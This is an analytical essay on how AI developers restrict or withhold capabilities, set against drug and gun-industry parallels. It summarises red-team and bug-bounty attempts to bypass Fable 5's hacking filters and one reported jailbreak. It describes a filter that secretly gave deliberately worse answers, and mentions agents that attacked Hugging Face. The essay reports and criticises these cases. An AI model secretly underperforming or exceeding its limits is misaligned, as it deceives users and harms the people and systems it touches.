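Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to get past Fable 5's hacking safeguards. In the table below, a universal bypass is one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit benchmark, no evasion | 410 long attempts to attack flaws in a browser engine | Filters flagged 407, after 27 turns on average |
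| Automated attacker (Anthropic) | An AI agent had up to 400 turns per short task and could start again when blocked | 5% of tasks completed with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8, 73% with Opus 4.7 |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two bypasses, each for a single task, and no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 | No bypass |
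| Trajectory Labs | Several days of expert work, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One working attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks, but no universal bypass |
| AISI | Manual and automated attempts on the final safeguards | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, some multi-step work after about two more days, no reliable completion of long tasks |

These results are much better than those Anthropic's researchers reported for the open-weight GLM-5.3, though the tasks were different. They are also a large improvement over those for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released with weaker hacking filters.

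The strongest evidence of weakness comes from AISI, whose expert testers made progress within hours against the same safeguards that customers got. AISI warned that its testing window was short and that the time its team needed does not measure how robust the safeguards are. The 100,000 attempts in the bug bounties are less reassuring than they might seem, because participants could not use the API to automate their attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block, as Anthropic's own automated attacker could. Anthropic said it expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be perfect.

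The first important failure became public almost at once. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the export controls of 12 June. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. This defence serves Anthropic's interests, but outsiders can check it because the company named the models. If it is right, the filter's failure gave no one a new ability.

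A failure rate also has to take account of repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If monitoring closes the account after ten attempts, the probability drops to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds a method that works can reuse it or share it until the developer notices. But getting help with a task that has many steps is harder than getting an answer to a single question, since the filter can trigger at every step. That probably explains why AISI got answers to single questions much sooner than anything close to a full attack.

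### Why filter instead of withholding?

The best argument for filters is that they restrict the dangerous part of a product and leave the rest on sale. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no handover to Opus 4.8. Withholding the model would have prevented those sessions too.

An average like this, however, hides which users the filters affect most. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so biologists met the filters constantly, while a novelist may never notice them. Telling beneficial biology from harmful biology is difficult even for people. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because, it wrote, the alternative was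 to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until it had a better filter.

Anthropic could then correct the filter while people used the model, whereas a drug maker would need months to rewrite its distribution contracts. On 7 August it introduced a version that cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional drug research. Earlier, after Amazon's report, Anthropic had trained a stricter hacking filter within about two and a half weeks. It blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The later Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

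Filters also let a developer keep its income, which should make them last longer than a refusal to sell. By the reasoning that applied to Monsanto's promise, keeping that income also makes them weak evidence of motive. The clearest case is the filter on work to build frontier AI. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares the filter to Microsoft forbidding programmers to write competing applications on Windows. A developer worried about safety and one worried about competitors would both want this filter, so we cannot tell from it which worry came first.

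### Hard to check and easy to change

That same filter was the best example of a safeguard that users could not see. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user, rather than refusing them or handing them to another model. Anthropic had disclosed this in its 300-plus-page system card, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had done its best. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the filter to send such requests to a weaker Opus model and notify the user.

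Critics could object because Anthropic had written the practice down. A developer that loosened a filter and told nobody would be harder to catch. Finding one vial of Pfizer's midazolam in an execution chamber proves that the company's restriction failed, but a single harmful answer from a model proves very little, because everybody expects filters to fail sometimes. An outsider would need to send roughly a thousand forbidden requests to tell a filter that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, and the developer might close the account long before the test was finished.

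Outside testers reduce this problem. AISI and the US government's CAISI have both examined Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI found them extraordinarily strong. But a test only shows how the filter worked that day. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to keep safeguards "equally or more robust" over time and to publish regular updates, while warning that specifics may change. This is more than a bare assurance, though the policy is voluntary and Anthropic revised it five times between February and July 2026. The company did announce the August change to its biology filter, which most users wanted.

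Some loosening of the filters is by design, as other models catch up. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic said the filters are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It was less concerned about flaws that others can find, since defenders benefit from finding them too. Its draft scale for rating bypasses works the same way. In a hypothetical example, a bypass that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would rate as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. It would rate zero today, because every scanner detects it.

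This is sensible, because blocking a question that any rival will answer mainly inconveniences honest users. It also means the restriction shrinks as rivals catch up. If an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic's stated reason for blocking that work in Fable no longer applies. Such filters therefore gain about as much time as withholding the model would.

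### Is "moratorium" the right word?

If someone asks Fable 5 to write ransomware and the model declines, the refusal is an end-use restriction. Anthropic still sells the model, even to that person, who can go on to ask it something else.

The biology filter is harder to classify, but it is an end-use restriction, like Amazon's pause on police use of face recognition. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly decided to withhold an ability from its general customers for a time, although it could have supplied it. That resembles a product moratorium, but the company was preparing to give approved researchers the same ability. If Anthropic had blocked the topic for every outside customer, "moratorium" would fit that one ability, though not the model.

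A developer that never trained an ability into its model has nothing finished to withhold. As with Monsanto's sterile seeds, the word "withhold" fits only loosely, and only if the developer could have included the ability and says publicly what it left out. Yet this restriction would be the hardest to undo quietly, because the company would have to train the model further, while it can switch off a filter in an afternoon.

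Anthropic's later pause on general releases clearly fits the definition. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had used filters since June to avoid withholding a model. When it decided in the autumn that they were too weak for its next models, it went back to not selling.

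## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that binds a firm only if its rivals do the same. Since February 2026, the strongest promises in Anthropic's written safety policy have applied only when Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are being careful too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic's November 2026 pause on new releases was not conditional on what other developers did. Pfizer also attached no such condition when it restricted sales of its drugs used in executions, probably because it had much less to lose if a competitor kept selling.

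### Two developers and two drug makers

Suppose two AI developers each earn $5 billion a year, and each must decide whether to release a risky new model. (All the numbers here are invented.) If only one releases, $4 billion of yearly profit moves to it from the other. A release also creates dangers that cost both firms money, for instance through harsh new laws or a disaster that hurts everybody. The first release costs each firm $5 billion. If the other firm then releases too, each loses only $2 billion more, because most of the danger already exists.

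The table gives each firm's result in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, −4 | −2, −2 |

Both firms do best if both hold back. But if B releases, A loses $4 billion by holding back and only $2 billion by releasing, so A releases too. With these payoffs, a promise to hold back as long as the other firm does works well, because neither firm gains by breaking it first.

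The result depends on three amounts: the profit that moves (s), the cost to each firm of the first release (a), and the extra cost of the other release (b). When its rival holds back, a firm does better by holding back too if a > s. When its rival releases, the firm does better by holding back only if b > s.

| s | a | b | What each firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | Copies its rival |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Releases, whatever its rival does |
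| 1 | 5 | 2 | Holds back, whatever its rival does |

When *a* falls to 3, perhaps because outsiders bear more of the harm, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would make $6 billion by releasing alone, but $5 billion if both held back. Both therefore release and earn nothing. A conditional promise does not help, because each firm gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. To deter this, a government would have to fine a firm more than $1 billion for releasing alone.

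Axios called the AI developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, since any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But a firm that would hold back if its rivals did also faces that risk. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would release even if it were sure that nobody else would. We can't tell from a developer's public statements which kind of firm it is, because either kind would call for everyone to slow down.

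Even a firm that wants to copy its rival has to guess what the rival will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A can expect 9q − 4 from holding back and 6q − 2 from releasing, so holding back is better only if q is above two-thirds. Suppose A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, and a single release would do the damage in the table. The chance that all four hold back is about 66%, just below the two-thirds A needs. A conditional promise can therefore fail among firms that all mean well if they cannot check on one another.

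Suppose two drug makers each earn $100 million a year by selling an anaesthetic to hospitals. Selling it for executions would bring in another $0.2 million in total, and any company that did so would lose $3 million through bad press and lost customers. The results are in millions of dollars.

| | B refuses prisons | B sells to prisons |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses prisons** | 100, 100 | 100, 97.2 |
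| **A sells to prisons** | 97.2, 100 | 97.1, 97.1 |

If A refuses, it makes $100 million whatever B does, because B's sale to a prison does not take hospital customers from A. This would still be true if execution sales were ten times larger. The real sums were also small, since thiopental was a tiny part of Hospira's sales, even counting sales to hospitals.

Secrecy lowers the penalty a pharmacy can expect for selling. Indiana paid $275,000 for its six vials. At that price, a seller with a 5% chance of exposure could profit despite a $3 million penalty, because the penalty would cost it $150,000 on average.

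### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a listed capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, describes the original as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

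The pledge always had an exception for what other developers did, and Anthropic widened it in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, quotes both versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Under the 2024 version, an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception if it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then press the US government to act.

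The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company developed better filters, and it put the full set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, into effect in May 2025. The same month, it narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. Other companies copied the idea, and Williams and Freund count 11 with similar frameworks.

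On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Long laboratory trials would have been better evidence, but by the time the trials finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. And some of the safeguards it expected to need later were probably impossible for any single company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible".

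Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the rewrite mainly affected future ones. For example, protecting weights against theft by the most capable states became a recommendation for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that some people think the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Whether dropping such a pledge counts as a failed moratorium depends on the scoring criteria.

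The most important difference may be the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the old policy pointed towards a pause and the new one lets it continue.

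### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists three commitments about competitors in its Appendix A.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
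| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | Protection at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

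The policy sets a very high bar for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so these commitments did not oblige Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April.

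In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation. It writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first commitment requires, because its American rivals are close behind. The promise to match the others no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, because it requires evidence about all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

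If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies already create, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

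### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI wrote its own exception for rivals in April 2025, six months after Anthropic had widened its clause. It applies to models with what OpenAI calls High or Critical capabilities. A model has High capability if, for instance, it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, or could carry out whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) normally requires strong safeguards before the company can release such a model. If another developer releases one without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements on four conditions, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also summarises:

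1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risks have changed in this way.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The full framework adds that it will share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of several parts of the new framework, including this clause. The conditions do prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards quietly or lowering them to its rival's level. But OpenAI only has to stay above that level, which the least careful developer may set very low. The test of overall risk is also weaker when several firms apply it separately. If five developers relax their safeguards and each raises the risk by 2%, each can call its contribution small, though together they raise the risk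 by about 10%.

Under the framework's stricter rule for Critical capabilities, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework, although Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new one was on the way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, is separate and does not replace the 2025 framework.

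### Could pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main reason for making its promises conditional is that a pause by one careful developer could backfire. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the February version, makes the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on all AI developers together.
2. If one careful developer pauses, others with weaker safeguards carry on and set the pace.
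3. The developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research or benefit the public in other ways.
4. That loss adds more risk than the pause removes.

The conclusion depends on the last premise, which Anthropic does not state. That premise is also the hardest to support, because nobody has measured either side of the comparison.

Few people would dispute that the risk depends on every developer, but it is less certain whether the others would carry on if one held back. OpenAI held Astra back in August 2026 although no agreement required it to. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" and kept that sentence in the July version.

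The damage to safety research depends on how long the pause lasts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, a developer that stopped training new models could keep learning from those it already had, at least for a while. But in a pause of several years, the developer would probably lose the income that pays for its research, and its old models might no longer resemble the dangerous ones.

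Another problem is that every developer can use this argument. If each believes it is the careful one, none will pause. One of them may be right, but outsiders can't tell which from the argument alone.

Conditional promises can also fail together. Suppose three developers each promise to keep strict safeguards as long as the other two do. If one drops its safeguards, the other two are released at once, even if they had no other reason to change, whereas unconditional promises would still bind them. A developer in another country, or one that never promised anything, could also set off such a chain. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, is the kind of event that could start one.

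One reply is that an unconditional promise is worth little if the company will abandon it under pressure. Williams and Freund mostly accept this. They write that Anthropic could have kept its pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause. The escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the pledge openly and add other measures, such as a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use.

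They reacted badly to the change at first. They thought the pledge had made Anthropic less likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They came to worry less, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still criticise the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding, and fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

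Another problem is that the companies judge their own exceptions. Anthropic sets its own safety goals and grades its own progress. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, though the board can reverse their decisions. Williams and Freund suggest some unconditional promises that would burden Anthropic little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level.

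The argument against pausing alone also depends on the assumption that governments would not react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to solve the collective problem. A report calling the risk unacceptable would have much less effect if the company that published it carried on. A pause that led to a law binding every developer could reduce risk even if the company that paused lost money.

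A little evidence suggests that governments respond to measures short of a pause. Axios credits Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure about Mythos with prompting the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic had revealed a danger and restricted one model while it continued to develop others. No leading developer has tried a long, expensive pause, so nobody knows whether one would achieve more.

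### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by September. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

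The statement's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the option exists if the world needs it. They don't call for a slowdown itself or say when anyone should use those tools, and the statement doesn't bind their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that companies should start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

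Amodei went further in his September essay, which called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

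His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

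The evaluators matter because a conditional promise works only if companies know what their rivals are doing. In the two-developer example, a firm had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. An evaluator inside the rival could provide that confidence or show that it was unjustified. Amodei compares this arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But evaluators can't make a company hold back if it would gain by releasing anyway. A government would have to change the company's incentives. OpenAI seemed to recognise this in October, when it proposed combining collective action by developers with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier.

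Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A joint slowdown is easiest for whoever is ahead, since it tends to preserve the lead. Amodei presents a similar effect as a benefit, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is behind may want something in return for agreeing.

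Competition law also limits what rivals may agree among themselves, which is partly why Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

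## How customers and governments respond: firearms and AI

A company that withholds a product has to consider how its customers and government will respond, as well as its rivals. In the American gun market, buyers are unusually willing to boycott a company over politics, and governments have both rewarded and punished businesses for restricting sales.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement of 2000

By early 2000, about 30 American cities and counties had sued gun makers over the costs of gun violence, and the Clinton administration was threatening further legal action. On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, the country's largest handgun maker, signed an agreement with the federal government to escape this litigation. It promised to supply locks with its handguns, to develop guns that only an authorised user could fire, and to sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. Under the code, a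 customer buying several handguns could take one home immediately but had to wait two weeks for the others. Dealers had to apply such rules to every brand they sold.

Pfizer later put conditions on its wholesalers in much the same way, but Smith & Wesson had far less leverage. Wholesalers that break Pfizer's rules can lose medicines they cannot easily get elsewhere, but gun dealers could drop Smith & Wesson and sell Glocks and Rugers instead, and some did. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, accused the company of surrendering, and many gun owners stopped buying from it. Smith & Wesson laid off 125 workers that October. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for about $112 million in 1987 and sold it in May 2001 for $15 million, with the buyer also taking on its debts. The boycott probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since gun sales were falling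 across the industry.

The governments that had wanted the agreement tried to help Smith & Wesson. Several cities dropped the company from their lawsuits, and dozens of local governments promised to favour makers with similar safety standards when buying police guns. The attorneys general of New York and Connecticut investigated whether competitors had organised the boycott illegally. None of this made up for the lost customers, and no other large maker signed the agreement.

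The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, did not enforce the agreement. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits of this kind, which removed the threat that had led to the agreement. Smith & Wesson won its customers back, and in 2006 it launched an AR-15-style rifle.

### Dick's, Walmart and Colt

Dick's was in a safer position when it stopped selling assault-style rifles in February 2018, because most of its customers came for shoes and sports equipment. The gun industry's trade association still expelled the chain, and the gun makers Mossberg and Springfield Armory stopped supplying it. Edward Stack, the chain's chief executive, later estimated that the policy cost about $250 million in sales, or roughly 3% of a year's revenue.

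Some shoppers supported Dick's, but its most lasting benefit came from freeing shelf space. It replaced guns with other goods in ten stores where hunting products sold poorly, and those stores then did better than the rest of the chain. In 2019 it began removing guns from 125 more. Stack's original decision was expensive, but the later removals were probably good business anyway.

Walmart raised its minimum age for buying guns to 21 on the same day as Dick's. In August 2019 a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and a month later the company said it would stop selling handgun ammunition and the types of rifle ammunition used in military-style weapons. It expected its share of the American ammunition market to fall from around 20% to between 6% and 9%. The NRA predicted that customers would go elsewhere, which was plausible because thousands of other shops sold the same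 ammunition. Gun-control groups praised Walmart, and its total American sales kept growing.

Colt's decision looked similar but had a different cause. On 19 September 2019, Colt said it would suspend production of AR-15-style rifles for civilians. Its chief executive, Dennis Veilleux, said that military and police orders were filling its factory and that the civilian market already had plenty of manufacturing capacity, though many people connected the suspension with the El Paso shooting. The government influenced the decision only by placing large orders. Colt resumed making civilian rifles the following year.

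Customers can punish a company severely if most of its income comes from people who object and those people can easily switch. Both were true of Smith & Wesson, but only the second was true of Dick's and Walmart. AI developers are more like the retailers, since few businesses that use a chatbot or coding agent would boycott its maker on principle for being too careful. Those customers might still leave for a rival with a better model.

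Governments have also punished companies for restricting their dealings with the gun industry. In 2018 Citigroup required its business customers to stop selling guns to people under 21, and Bank of America said it would stop lending to companies that made military-style guns for civilians. Louisiana responded that August by excluding both banks from a $600 million bond sale. A 2021 Texas law denied many government contracts to companies that "discriminate" against the gun industry. In June 2025 Citigroup dropped its policy, citing concerns about fair access to banking.

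### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human deciding to. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's limits were end-use restrictions on a government buyer, like those drug makers placed on state prisons, but the Pentagon had much more power over its supplier than a prison department did.

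In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second implied that Claude was unsafe to use.

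Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon found a substitute within hours because OpenAI had accepted the wording about lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that night and said the contract still protected similar limits.

Consumers reacted the opposite way, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free-app chart the next day. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, whose maximum value was about 2% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The designation was potentially far more expensive, because defence contractors also had reason to drop Claude.

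Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that companies must challenge in different places. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March 2026 and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld that designation two to one. Because the rulings concern different laws, winning in California did not free Anthropic from the second designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, but the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

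The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This creates a problem for any developer that wants to restrict how a government uses its models. A developer can enforce end-use restrictions better than a drug maker can because it keeps control of its product after the sale, but that control also makes military buyers worry that the developer might alter or disable a tool during an operation. The developer could remove that worry by giving the military a fixed copy of the model to run itself, but it would then have little besides the contract to enforce its limits.

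### What three state laws make binding

A law can make a voluntary policy partly binding by requiring the company to publish and follow it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported three state laws that do this: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The main duties in California and New York fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

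| Law | Takes effect | What developers publish | What they report | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
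| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious safety incidents | Yearly, from 2028 |

California requires a framework to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards but must then follow the framework. California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

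A developer can still weaken its framework. California's law requires it to publish a significant change within 30 days and give its reasons, but it needs nobody's permission. Quietly ignoring a promise in the framework would break the law, but a company could avoid this by openly deleting the promise first. Illinois's audits should make it harder to ignore a framework, but auditors who check whether a company follows its rules cannot require stricter ones.

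Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for California and Europe, and Anthropic wrote one for California. California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, but the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

California's law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the same developer. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The duty to publish a report with each new frontier model may therefore not apply to most of them, although Anthropic publishes such reports voluntarily.

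New York came closest to requiring AI developers to withhold dangerous models. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that rule before the law took effect. The law's remaining duties also face political opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

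### Official requests and orders

The federal government has mostly relied on pressure rather than new laws. The clearest case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in the mathematics behind some online encryption while testing unreleased models. Both reported the flaws to the US government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones.

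*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei calls it unclear, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had almost stopped in November.

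The joint statement OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) issued on 5 December does not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is an odd argument for companies that stopped willingly, so they may have complied without agreeing. But Sam Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such work is done.

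Geo News reports that the NSA is considering more permanent controls. AI company staff might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a particular problem for companies with foreign researchers, some of whom could lose access to their own work.

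Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The timing partly supports him. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

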